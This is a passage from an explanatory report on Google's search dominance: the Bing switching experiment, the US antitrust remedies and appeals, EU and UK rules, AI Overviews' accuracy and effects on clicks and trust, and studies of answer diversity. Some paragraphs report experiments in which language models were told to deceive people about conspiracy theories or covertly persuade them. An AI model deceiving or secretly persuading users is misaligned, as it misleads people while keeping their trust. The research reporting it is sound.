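| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 25.9% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 11.1% | +$0.01 |

Removing every friction would more than double Bing's share, but Google would still have about three quarters of the market. On these estimates, most of Google's lead on desktop computers comes from people preferring it, and a smaller but substantial part from people not knowing or not thinking about the alternative.

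However, users may prefer Google partly because they are used to it. Most participants had presumably used Google for years, and over half of those who stayed with Bing said that two weeks had been enough to get used to it. Allcott and colleagues found that their predictions of market share hardly change if they assume the two weeks formed a habit rather than corrected a belief. The distinction matters more for lock-in, because if a search engine feels better when it is familiar, some of what they model as Google's higher quality could be a result of its early lead. A two-month experiment can't show what people would prefer if they had used Bing for years instead.

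Choice screens raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, because they ask people to choose before they have learned anything about the alternatives. If people using Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, also had to choose, Google's overall share would rise slightly. About nine tenths of the $5.92 gain from removing frictions would go to Edge users, mostly because many of them would rather use Google. Many of the people harmed by inattention are therefore using Bing, the smaller search engine.

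Making Bing the default everywhere would have a much larger effect, but it would leave many inattentive people with a search engine they like much less. A two-week trial of Bing followed by a choice screen would avoid most of that loss, because people would get to know Bing and then have to decide. The researchers concede that this approach would be hard to put into practice.

Microsoft could also pay people to try Bing. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect this kind of solution from the owner of an underrated product, and Microsoft already offers rewards worth up to $10 a month. In the simulation, an extra $10 every two weeks raises Bing's share to 48%. But that would be very expensive, and people could open several accounts or run pointless searches to collect the money.

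### How much Google's data is worth

To measure the increasing returns from click data, Allcott and colleagues took 43,991 search terms that Bing had not seen in the previous year and followed them as searches accumulated.

The researchers counted only changes in clicks that they could attribute to Bing putting a different result at the top of the page. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. When a news story breaks, for example, the first people to search for it may click more eagerly than those who search later, regardless of how good the results are.

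The study found that more data improves search results, but by less and less. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 past searches for a term helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. The study estimates that if Bing had all of Google's data, the share of searches in which people click the top result would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%. Users also seem to respond weakly to better results. The feedback loop, in which more users provide data that improves results and attracts still more users, therefore adds only about 1% to the effect of other policies on market share.

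This is evidence against strong reinforcement through data, at least between two companies that are already large. By the same estimates, however, going from one past search to 5,000 raises the click rate by 6.1 points, but going from 300 to 1,900 raises it by only 1.5. Google's data might therefore greatly help a start-up that has almost none, while helping Bing only a little.

The researchers describe this part of their work as more speculative than the rest. They estimated the effect from new search terms and extended the estimate to common ones. They also left out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of crawling the web over more users.

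Google's click data also reflect its own rankings. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used a browser extension to randomly rearrange search results for more than 80 people over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, which shows that people click on the top result partly because of its position. A rival that trained on Google's click data would therefore learn what users wanted, but also pick up some of Google's earlier decisions about what to show them. Sharing data could help competitors catch up while making their results more alike.

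### How far the experiment can be trusted

The study covers only desktop computers, which accounted for 55% of web traffic in 2023. Switching could be harder on phones, where people also search through assistants and search bars outside the browser. The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than the average American adult. They also belonged to a paid survey panel, so they may have been unusually willing to switch search engines for $10.

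The researchers have ties to both Google and Microsoft. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff previously worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. Gentzkow has been a litigation consultant for Google and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. In an article for ProMarket, a publication based at the University of Chicago, the researchers say that Microsoft had no right to review the paper. They filed a plan for the main analysis before collecting any data, which limited their freedom to pick favourable results. The findings don't consistently favour either company, since most people do prefer Google, but Google benefits from their unfamiliarity with Bing.

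The experiment is also limited to lists of links, not AI search, because the researchers recruited participants shortly before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. It measures which search engine people use and how they rate it, but not whether they believe what they read there.

### What the American court ordered

In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely through exclusive agreements that made it the default. Judge Amit Mehta decided on the remedies in September 2025, and the court's *Final Judgment* (2025) set out the exact terms in December. The terms took effect in February 2026 and will normally last six years.

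Google may still pay to be the default, but no longer for exclusivity. It cannot require phone makers to install Google Search, Chrome or its Gemini chatbot in return for access to its app store, or pay them to keep rival search engines or chatbots off their phones. Default agreements must end after a year. Apple and other browser makers must be free to promote competitors and to choose a different default for, say, private browsing.

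Google must also help its competitors directly. Qualifying competitors can buy, at marginal cost, a list of the web pages in Google's index and some of the user data behind two of its ranking models, including RankEmbed. They can also use Google's search results to answer some of their users' queries for up to five years. They can do this for at most 40% of their US queries in the first year, and the limit then falls to give them a reason to build their own search engines.

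The Justice Department had also asked for the sale of Chrome, compulsory choice screens and a complete ban on payments for default positions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta recalls rejecting these requests. He thought a payment ban would harm the phone and browser makers that rely on the money.

Generative AI was barely an issue when the case began, but it did much to shape the remedies. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* quotes Mehta as saying that its emergence "changed the course of this case". He saw chatbots as a serious threat to ordinary search engines and wanted to stop Google from using its dominance in search to win the new market. Google argued that chatbots lay outside the markets in which it had broken the law. Mehta included them in the remedies anyway, reasoning that they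 can meet many of the same needs for information.

The judgment covers any generative AI product that has, as a main function, answering questions on a wide range of topics using publicly available information. This includes Gemini but not tools that only edit photos or draft emails. The rules on exclusivity and one-year contracts apply to both Gemini and Google Search. Competing AI companies can also apply for Google's data, and Mehta mentioned OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as one that should have no trouble renewing its eligibility each year. The judgment is meant to give people more alternatives, but it does not regulate the accuracy of AI answers, so people still have to decide which products to trust.

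If the Bing experiment is right, the success of these remedies depends largely on whether more people try something other than Google. Ending exclusivity allows a phone maker to choose a different default but doesn't give it a reason to. Mehta acknowledged that distributors would have an incentive to stay with Google because it can pay more. One-year contracts let rivals bid more often, but this won't help them much if Google wins every time.

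Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars (2026), in a brief supporting the government's appeal, argue that rivals bidding against Google for default status will lose every time. A monopoly earns more than two competitors would earn combined, so Google has more to lose from a rival's entry than the rival has to gain. They propose "Pay for Half", a rule under which Google could buy default status on only a fraction of devices, and other companies would compete for the rest.

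Pay for Half would expose many more people to alternatives, which the experiment suggests would work. It would also leave some inattentive people with a search engine they like less. The researchers estimate from a simulation that making Bing the default everywhere would cost each person $73 per year, and a partial version would presumably cost less. Adding a choice screen after a few weeks would reduce the harm further. In their ProMarket article, Allcott and colleagues favour a combination of this kind, with a ban on buying defaults followed by a delayed choice. Mehta had declined to consider a partial ban because he had too little evidence about it.

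Based on the experiment, the data-sharing rules look weak if Bing is the main beneficiary. They look more promising for new AI companies, which gain the most from their first few thousand examples. Access to Google's search results may help these companies more than click data would, because it immediately gives them usable answers to rare queries. But better results don't help a company that people never try, and the experiment found that most Google users wouldn't notice an improvement in Bing because they never see it.

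### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. Google did so in January 2026 and wants the higher court to overturn the whole finding that it broke the law. In a later filing, it argued that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) defends the finding and asks for tougher remedies. The department argues that Mehta should have asked whether a payment ban was necessary to restore competition before he considered the harm to other companies. Two of the economists who ran the Bing experiment, Allcott and Gentzkow, also filed a brief, and a third, Salz, signed a different one.

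The appeals court has not yet ruled. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, both sides asked it to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026. The remedies remain in force in the meantime, although the most ambitious ones have been slow to start. In May, Mehta refused Google's request to suspend part of the judgment because data sharing was still months away, as MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports. Google and the government have also been arguing in his court over how to carry out the remedies.

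Nobody can yet say whether the remedies work. If Google's share stays the same over the next year or two, that could be because people prefer Google or because its payments still keep them from trying anything else. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes Mehta as "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if competition does not substantially recover.

### Rules in the European Union and Britain

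The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, has applied to Google since March 2024. It requires Google to show people a choice of search engines on Android phones and in Chrome. It also requires Google to give competing search engines access, on fair terms, to anonymised data about rankings, queries, clicks and views.

Europe's experience with choice screens fits the experiment well. Google introduced one on Android phones after a 2018 EU antitrust decision. A study found that it reduced Google's market share by less than two percentage points, close to the 1.3 points that Allcott and colleagues predict for desktop computers. The agreement is reassuring because the two studies used different methods, devices and countries.

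In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do under the data-sharing rule, including whether AI chatbot makers can have the data. It also opened proceedings to specify how Google must let rival AI assistants use the Android features available to Gemini. By the logic of the experiment, the Android measure could matter more. People can more easily try an assistant, and keep using it, if it works as smoothly as Gemini on an Android phone, while more click data has no effect on people who never open the app.

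In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the authority to impose rules designed for the company. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's more conversational search feature, but not the separate Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the authority proposed its first rules, which included choice screens on Android and in Chrome, fair ranking of results, and a way for publishers to keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving Google Search.

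The proposed choice screens would probably have little effect on market share, for the same reasons as in the EU. The rule for publishers has a different purpose. It would reduce what a website loses by withdrawing from AI answers, so it might help preserve alternative sources even if everyone kept using Google. An experiment on which search engine people choose can't show whether that would work.

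### ChatGPT, Gemini and the growth of new entrants

ChatGPT's success is strong evidence that defaults don't decide everything. When it appeared, OpenAI had neither a phone operating system nor a popular browser to promote it through. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

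The experience-good explanation would predict this for a product that is different enough. Bing looks much like Google, so people who are content with Google have little reason to try it, and the researchers had to pay them to do so. ChatGPT could write an essay or explain a line of code, which a search engine couldn't do, and people tried it out of curiosity. A new company can apparently attract users despite the default if it offers something visibly new. This is harder for a company whose answers are merely more accurate, because its advantage is less obvious.

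ChatGPT's growth also doesn't show that people have left Google, since someone can use a chatbot for writing and a search engine for everything else. During the remedies trial, even the government's lawyers accepted that generative AI was not yet a replacement for search, and Mehta found that each still had uses that the other lacked. OpenAI's figures show at most that Google's position in search did not prevent another company from winning a huge audience for a related product.

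Google's own chatbot has grown quickly too. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026) reports that the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. Google can promote Gemini through Android, Chrome and its search engine, and the American judgment still allows it to pay other companies to make Gemini their default assistant, one year at a time. Dominance in search could carry over into AI through these channels. But Gemini's models have also improved, and the total doesn't separate people who went looking for the app from those who found it already on their phones.

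These figures are close but not directly comparable, because OpenAI counts weekly users of its products and Google counts monthly users of the Gemini app. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once a month, and a weekly count misses most of them. OpenAI's monthly total must therefore be at least 1.2 billion and is probably higher. But Google's figure leaves out everyone who sees its AI answers without opening Gemini.

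To separate the effect of distribution from that of quality, researchers would need to repeat Allcott and colleagues' search engine experiment with AI assistants. They would pay some Gemini users to try ChatGPT and some ChatGPT users to try Gemini, then make both groups choose between the two. If many people stayed with the assistant they had been paid to try, current market shares would owe a lot to which assistant reached users first. AI Overviews extend the power of defaults further, because they appear to people who have not chosen to use an AI assistant.

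## Google's AI Overviews and how far readers rely on them

People see AI Overviews without choosing to, so the size of the audience is poor evidence of trust. Researchers have measured how often overviews appear, how closely they follow their sources and how they affect clicks. These measurements don't show whether people believe overviews too readily. Testing that requires experiments in which the researchers know the overview is wrong.

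### How often overviews appear

Google decides search by search whether to show an overview and does not publish its exact criteria. To study them, Xu and colleagues collected the queries trending in the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026, and had a program type them into a browser with no search history. Of the 55,393 queries, 13.7% produced an overview. The rate was 64.7% for queries worded as questions and 9.5% for the rest, and it reached 84% for queries beginning with "how". By subject, the rate was 46% for hobbies and leisure, 27% for health and 7.5% for politics.

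The overall figure is probably higher for everyday searches, because half of the trending queries were about sport and two fifths were only two words long. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded the searches that 770 people made during their normal browsing in early 2026, and 42% of them triggered an overview. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked 900 US adults in March 2025 and found a figure of 18%. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but overviews did become more common. When Aral and colleagues sent Google identical queries in 2024 and 2025, the share with an overview in the United States rose from 42% to 67%.

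Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the subject. If so, overviews appear most often for the readers least able to spot a mistake.

### What overviews cite and claim

An overview typically cites eight pages. Nearly 30% of the cited domains are missing from the first page of ordinary results, but in the audit by Xu and colleagues these domains scored slightly higher for credibility than the cited domains that were on the first page, averaging 0.757 compared with 0.724. The scores range from 0 to 1 and combine expert and public ratings (Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook 0.41).

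Overviews also cite domains that score higher for credibility than those on the first page as a whole (0.73 against 0.61). About half of the links on the first page lead to social media and video sites, against 14% of the links in overviews. But most readers start at the top, and the top three links scored slightly higher than the overviews. Someone who relies on the overview therefore gets sources about as credible as the ones they would probably have opened. Aral and colleagues had found that overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search does. The two studies used different queries, dates and ways of counting, and the result seems to depend on such choices.

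An overview can cite good sources and still make claims they don't support. Of all the claims in the audit, 11% lacked support: for 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the point; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the overview; and for 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted one another. One overview said Artemis II orbits the Moon, but its source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit.

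The average overview makes about 13 claims, so these rates imply more than one unsupported claim per overview on average. The unsupported claims are concentrated in some overviews, however, and 42% of overviews had none. The true rate may be lower because the researchers' software did not read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall from 11% to 5.3%. The audit checked only whether the cited pages supported the claims, not whether the claims were true.

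These figures make it reasonable to trust overviews most of the time. A reader who checked a random claim would find support for it about nine times in ten, and might sensibly stop checking. Misplaced trust could then last, because users get less practice at catching a tool's mistakes when it makes fewer of them.

### How overviews affect clicks

Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found that people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, against 15% of visits to pages without one. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with an overview (26%) than after a page without one (16%).

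The association between overviews and fewer clicks may not be entirely causal. Someone who asks how many feet are in a mile is likely to get an overview but wouldn't have needed to open a website without one. A search for the name of a bank probably produces no overview, and the person is almost certain to click. After the researchers adjusted for the query's length and wording and for each person's habits, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an overview appeared, but they couldn't adjust for what people wanted to know. They also collected the results pages in April, several weeks after some of the searches, so a few people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

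Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by deciding at random who saw overviews. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who mainly used Google, in Chrome on a desktop computer. Everyone installed a browser extension, and the researchers offered a bonus for keeping it for two weeks. The extension changed nothing for 396 people. For another 374, it removed each overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of both groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

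The extension also recorded which searches would have produced an overview, so the researchers could compare like with like:

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
| Clicks to other websites per search, without ads | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that did not** | | |
| Clicks to other websites per search, without ads | 0.63 | 0.66 |
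| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews cut clicks by 38% in the searches where they appeared. In searches without overviews, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The reduction is 39.8% in a revised version of the paper from June 2026, according to PPC Land. People with overviews did not search more often, so websites did not regain the lost clicks through extra searches. Google says the remaining clicks are of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen report in a ProMarket article that visitors stayed no longer. Links inside the overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks.

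Overviews affected clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page, as more than 80% of them did. Google chooses where to put them, so the difference could partly reflect the kinds of question for which it places them lower.

The experiment also tested whether overviews still affect clicks after they are removed. Google had been showing them in the United States for about 20 months when the experiment began. Without them, people opened almost as many links on searches that would have shown an overview as on searches that never triggered one, and they were just as satisfied with Google. So 20 months of AI answers had apparently not broken the habit of opening websites. Going back to the ordinary links was easy for these people because the links were still on the page. It might be harder for someone who had relied only on a chatbot for years, and nobody could go back to websites that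 had closed in the meantime.

The extension sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. Many of them uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed were much less satisfied than the other groups and clicked on even fewer links, although the dropouts make the comparison of clicks unreliable. The group's resistance suggests that Google can't just move people to AI answers and expect them to stay.

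### Why fewer clicks are not the same as over-reliance

Someone who reads a pharmacy's opening hours in an overview and closes the page saves time and loses nothing if the hours are right. They have relied too much on the overview only if its hours are wrong and the pharmacy's website has the right ones. Agarwal and Sen did not record whether the overviews were accurate or whether anyone believed them.

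Many searches also end without a click for other reasons. Even with overviews hidden, 54% of the relevant searches ended that way. An analysis by the research company SparkToro, cited in UCLA Anderson Review, found that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. Some of those people had their answer, while others rephrased the question or gave up.

If trust in AI were the main reason for the fall in clicks, overviews should have reduced clicks most among people who trusted AI from the start. Agarwal and Sen had asked people about their trust beforehand. Clicks did fall more among those with more trust, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The differences by age and comfort with AI tools were clearer, with larger falls among older people and among those who felt more comfortable using the tools. Convenience could explain much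 of this.

Still, people who don't open the sources lose one chance to catch an error. If an overview contradicts a page it cites, as the one about Artemis II did, only a reader who opens the page can find out. In the Pew data, readers do this in about 1% of visits.

### What people do when the AI is wrong

Readers could easily dismiss some early errors, such as the May 2024 advice to put glue on pizza, so plausible errors are a better test of how far they rely on AI Overviews. Highlighting how confident the model is in each part of its answer may partly remedy over-reliance. In research that Aral and colleagues cite, this reduced over-reliance without slowing people down.

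Making evidence easy to see may help too. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict of true or false that was sometimes wrong. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, and could click to reveal two pieces of evidence. Most said the evidence was the most useful thing on the screen, whether the AI was right or wrong. People with more trust in the system used its explanations more, while those with less trust used the evidence more.

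People will therefore check an AI answer when checking is easy and somebody has asked them to judge it. Neither condition fully holds in a Google search. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier question-answering study in which the sources were behind links, and people opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. People still over-relied less on answers with sources, perhaps because the names of good sources were informative in themselves. But the study's researchers had vetted every source, which nobody does for an overview.

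People who don't find out that an answer was wrong have no reason to trust the system less. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,996 Americans talked to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model could both raise and lower belief. Afterwards, people it had argued into a theory rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those it had argued out of one. This shows that an AI system can mislead people without losing their trust, although the experiment tested deliberate deception rather than the ordinary errors of a search tool, and telling the model to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

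### Citations, popularity and trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested what makes people trust an AI answer. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults real AI Overviews for nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Everyone who saw a given query got the same information, but the researchers varied how it looked. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the answer was.

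Broken or invented reference links raised trust as much as valid ones did, and links had the most effect on people without a college degree. Links clearly raised trust for queries about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but the effect was not clear for the other six queries, which included vaccines and gun control. People may rely on an answer's appearance mainly when they have no firm view on the subject, although the study did not test that explanation.

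In another part of the experiment, some answers carried a note giving the percentage of users who had found them helpful. The researchers made up these percentages at random, between 65% and 95% for some answers and between 5% and 35% for others. People trusted the answers with high numbers more, even though the numbers were unrelated to quality. This shows that apparent trust from other people can create more trust, which is half of the loop that trust lock-in needs. Low numbers reduced trust, so a tool with a bad reputation might lose trust in the same way that a popular one gains it.

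Li and Aral also found that people trusted information slightly less when the page presented it as AI search than when it presented the same information as ordinary search results. This finding is less certain than the others because the effect did not hold up in one of their statistical checks. It may also be out of date, because they collected their data in 2024, when AI search was still new to most people.

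Coloured highlights that showed the model's confidence made people trust the answers less, even when some of the highlights marked high confidence. A company that wants people to use its AI answers gains from adding links, whether or not they are any good, and loses from showing doubt. Companies may therefore be unwilling to fix over-reliance themselves.

### Can summaries change opinions?

AI summaries could influence which side of a debate readers favour, as well as which facts they believe. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. (The lead author is not the Xu who led the audit.) Of the 12 results on each page, four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most people also saw an AI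 summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The summary repeated points from the results below it, so it changed the emphasis without adding information.

People's attitudes moved about 0.4 points on a six-point scale in whichever direction the summary leaned. That is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which counts as a small effect. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. Putting the summary at the top changed attitudes more than putting it in the middle, but made no detectable difference to intentions or policy views.

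People who trusted AI in general moved further towards the summary's position on most of these measures. That fits the worry that locked-in trust could lead to locked-in beliefs. But the researchers measured trust after people had seen the page, so some people may have reported more trust because the summary had just persuaded them. The study also did not test whether the new attitudes lasted until the next day, since the median participant finished it in under five minutes.

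A much longer experiment found much less influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 registered voters used a specially built chatbot for their everyday questions. After a four-week introduction, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. Support changed by 21 points among other participants, who used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

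The hidden arguments failed partly because people rarely heard them. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy, 40% of the group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. But lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, and a passing remark also seems to persuade far less than a full argument. On the researchers' main scale of opinion, the hidden arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open ones. Even if all of the hidden arguments' effect came from the 60% who heard one, it would average only about 0.06 among them.

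These results are less reassuring for search than for chat. The chatbot's subject had to come up in conversation, whereas someone who searches for the risks of raw milk has already raised the subject. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to search. During the introductory weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced one to others. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.10, so more than half of the effect remained. This falls well short of belief lock-in, which would require people to keep the opinion despite good evidence against it.

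### Trust after errors and over time

None of these experiments followed people for months after they had noticed an error in an AI answer. People might become more careful as they notice errors, or they might keep trusting the answers despite many errors because they seldom notice them or treat each one as a fluke. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could undo the false beliefs their model had encouraged, but someone can give up a belief and still trust the system that supplied it.

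The evidence on whether reliance grows with use is also thin. Li and Aral found that frequent users of AI search trusted it more, but people who trust a tool would use it more anyway. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the first four weeks, but participants were paid to use it and there was no comparison group at that stage. Agarwal and Sen found that people who had gone two weeks without overviews trusted AI-generated information as much as people who had kept them. Two weeks may be too short to undo any effect that 20 months of overviews had on trust, or overviews may have had little effect on it.

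Li and Aral thought that only search companies could test changes to AI search on people's real searches, and that the companies were unlikely to publish what they found. Agarwal and Sen have since shown that outsiders can run such tests with a browser extension. A similar year-long study could record whether people open fewer sources over time, and whether they start opening them again after an overview turns out to be wrong.

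## Whether AI answers narrow the range of information

If one person believes a wrong answer, someone who has read something else can correct them. This becomes harder if everyone asks the same AI system. How much harder depends on how varied the system's answers are, and the results of two large studies on this seem to conflict. One compared language models' writing with web pages and found less variety in the models' writing. The other, an experiment at the *Washington Post*, found that AI answers exposed readers to a wider range of topics.

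### Why variety matters

Suppose three people each check a yes-or-no question in a different source and go with the majority. Each source is right 80% of the time, and the sources make their mistakes independently. All three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three people instead ask one system that is right 80% of the time and gives them all the same answer, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time.

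Real sources are rarely so independent, because they tend to fail on the same hard questions. If every source gets the easier half of the questions right but only 60% of the harder half, each is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority of three is right only 82.4% of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that two AI models can agree more often than chance would predict simply because some questions are harder than others, so whether they agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one treats as normal.

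Asking several AI systems may add little independent information, because different systems often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the similarity between accurate models, because they would agree on correct answers that the key marks as wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions about future events, the errors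 of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together.

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many people relying on one algorithm, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. The obvious danger is a shock, such as a disease that kills the whole crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions even without a shock and when it is more accurate than the alternative.

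In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available. If they share a list, the second firm often gets that list's second choice. With its own list, it might hire a strong candidate who was ranked too low on the first.

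The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm, and each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time. Under a standard model of ranking errors (the Mallows model), the two people hired are worth 2.48 in total on average. If both firms use the same algorithm, which puts the best candidate first 59% of the time, the average total falls to 2.47. Yet neither firm would gain by returning to its own ranking while the other kept the algorithm, so this is lock-in in David's sense.

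Looking up information usually differs from hiring because one person can learn a fact without using it up. Even in hiring, the danger may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

The concern applies better to communities still looking for an answer. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 scientists, each with 20 yes-or-no choices about methods and beliefs. The value of each choice depended on five others, so a change that helped one scientist could hurt another. In each round, a scientist could copy a more successful colleague, ask an AI system, or change one choice at random. In one version, the AI system gave whoever asked a fifth of the choices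 made by one of the ten most successful scientists.

A community that shared this system improved quickly at first but then settled on an inferior solution, because everyone's approach became similar before they had explored enough. An AI system that tailored its advice to each scientist avoided this problem when people used it occasionally, but not when they used it heavily. With heavy use, the community did best when only half the scientists had access to the tailored AI. The result depends on assuming that the shared system can only pass on what somebody has already found. Still, it shows how early agreement could leave a community worse off in the long run, even if each piece of advice helps the person who takes it.

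### Measuring the variety of claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of answers from 27 language models released between late 2022 and 2025. They chose 155 topics, including general ones such as democracy and others about people and events from 12 countries. For each topic, they gave every model 200 differently worded requests, such as a request for an essay, once with the model alone and once with web pages it could draw on. This produced 1.7 million responses.

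They then had another language model split the responses into 70 million claims, and used software to group claims with the same meaning. Two claims went into the same group if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would count as one claim, however often the models repeated it.

Counting the groups would not be enough, because a model might make one claim almost every time and the rest hardly ever. The researchers therefore used Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat. If pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i, then

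diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict which claim will come next. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of claims. Four equally frequent claims score 4. If one makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, the score is about 2.6. A model that scores twice as high as another is effectively twice as varied.

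Comparing models after an equal number of requests can understate how much they differ in variety. After 200 requests, a repetitive model may have produced nearly all of its claims, while a more varied one may still have many rarer claims left. The researchers therefore estimated what proportion of each model's full range of claims they had seen, then discarded claims at random until that proportion was the same for every model.

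The researchers found that newer models generally produce more varied claims, except in the Qwen family from China. GPT-5, the most varied model in the study, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with 3,110 in up to 40 web pages that Google returned for the topic's name. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers had seen a smaller proportion of what the web contains than of what GPT-5 can produce.

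Giving models web pages to draw on raised the average score from about 940 to 1,600. The benefit depended on how varied the pages were, and it was larger for topics about the United States, perhaps because the researchers ran their searches from there. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if AI-written text fills the pages that models retrieve. They use the term "knowledge collapse" for a narrowing that leaves people with access to fewer and fewer ideas.

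Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same standard account. But the measure of variety counts false claims as well as true ones, and smaller models tend to make more mistakes, which raise the score if each one is different. Some of the extra variety in small models may therefore come from errors, and the same could be true of web pages.

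The study also compared the models' claims about topics from eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language, to see whose knowledge the models repeat. The claims reflected the English articles more for five countries and did not clearly reflect the local-language articles more for any country. The researchers wrote their requests in English, so people who ask in their own language might get different results. But many people use English to read about other countries, and they would mostly get the account that English speakers had written.

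These results don't suggest that AI answers are becoming steadily narrower. Developers have made models more varied in a few years, which would be surprising if the lack of variety were locked in. The comparison with the web also depends on what people would otherwise read. Hardly anyone opens 40 pages about one topic or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways, so the study compares what the two sources could offer a large number of people, rather than what one person takes away from them.

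### Variety that people have to ask for

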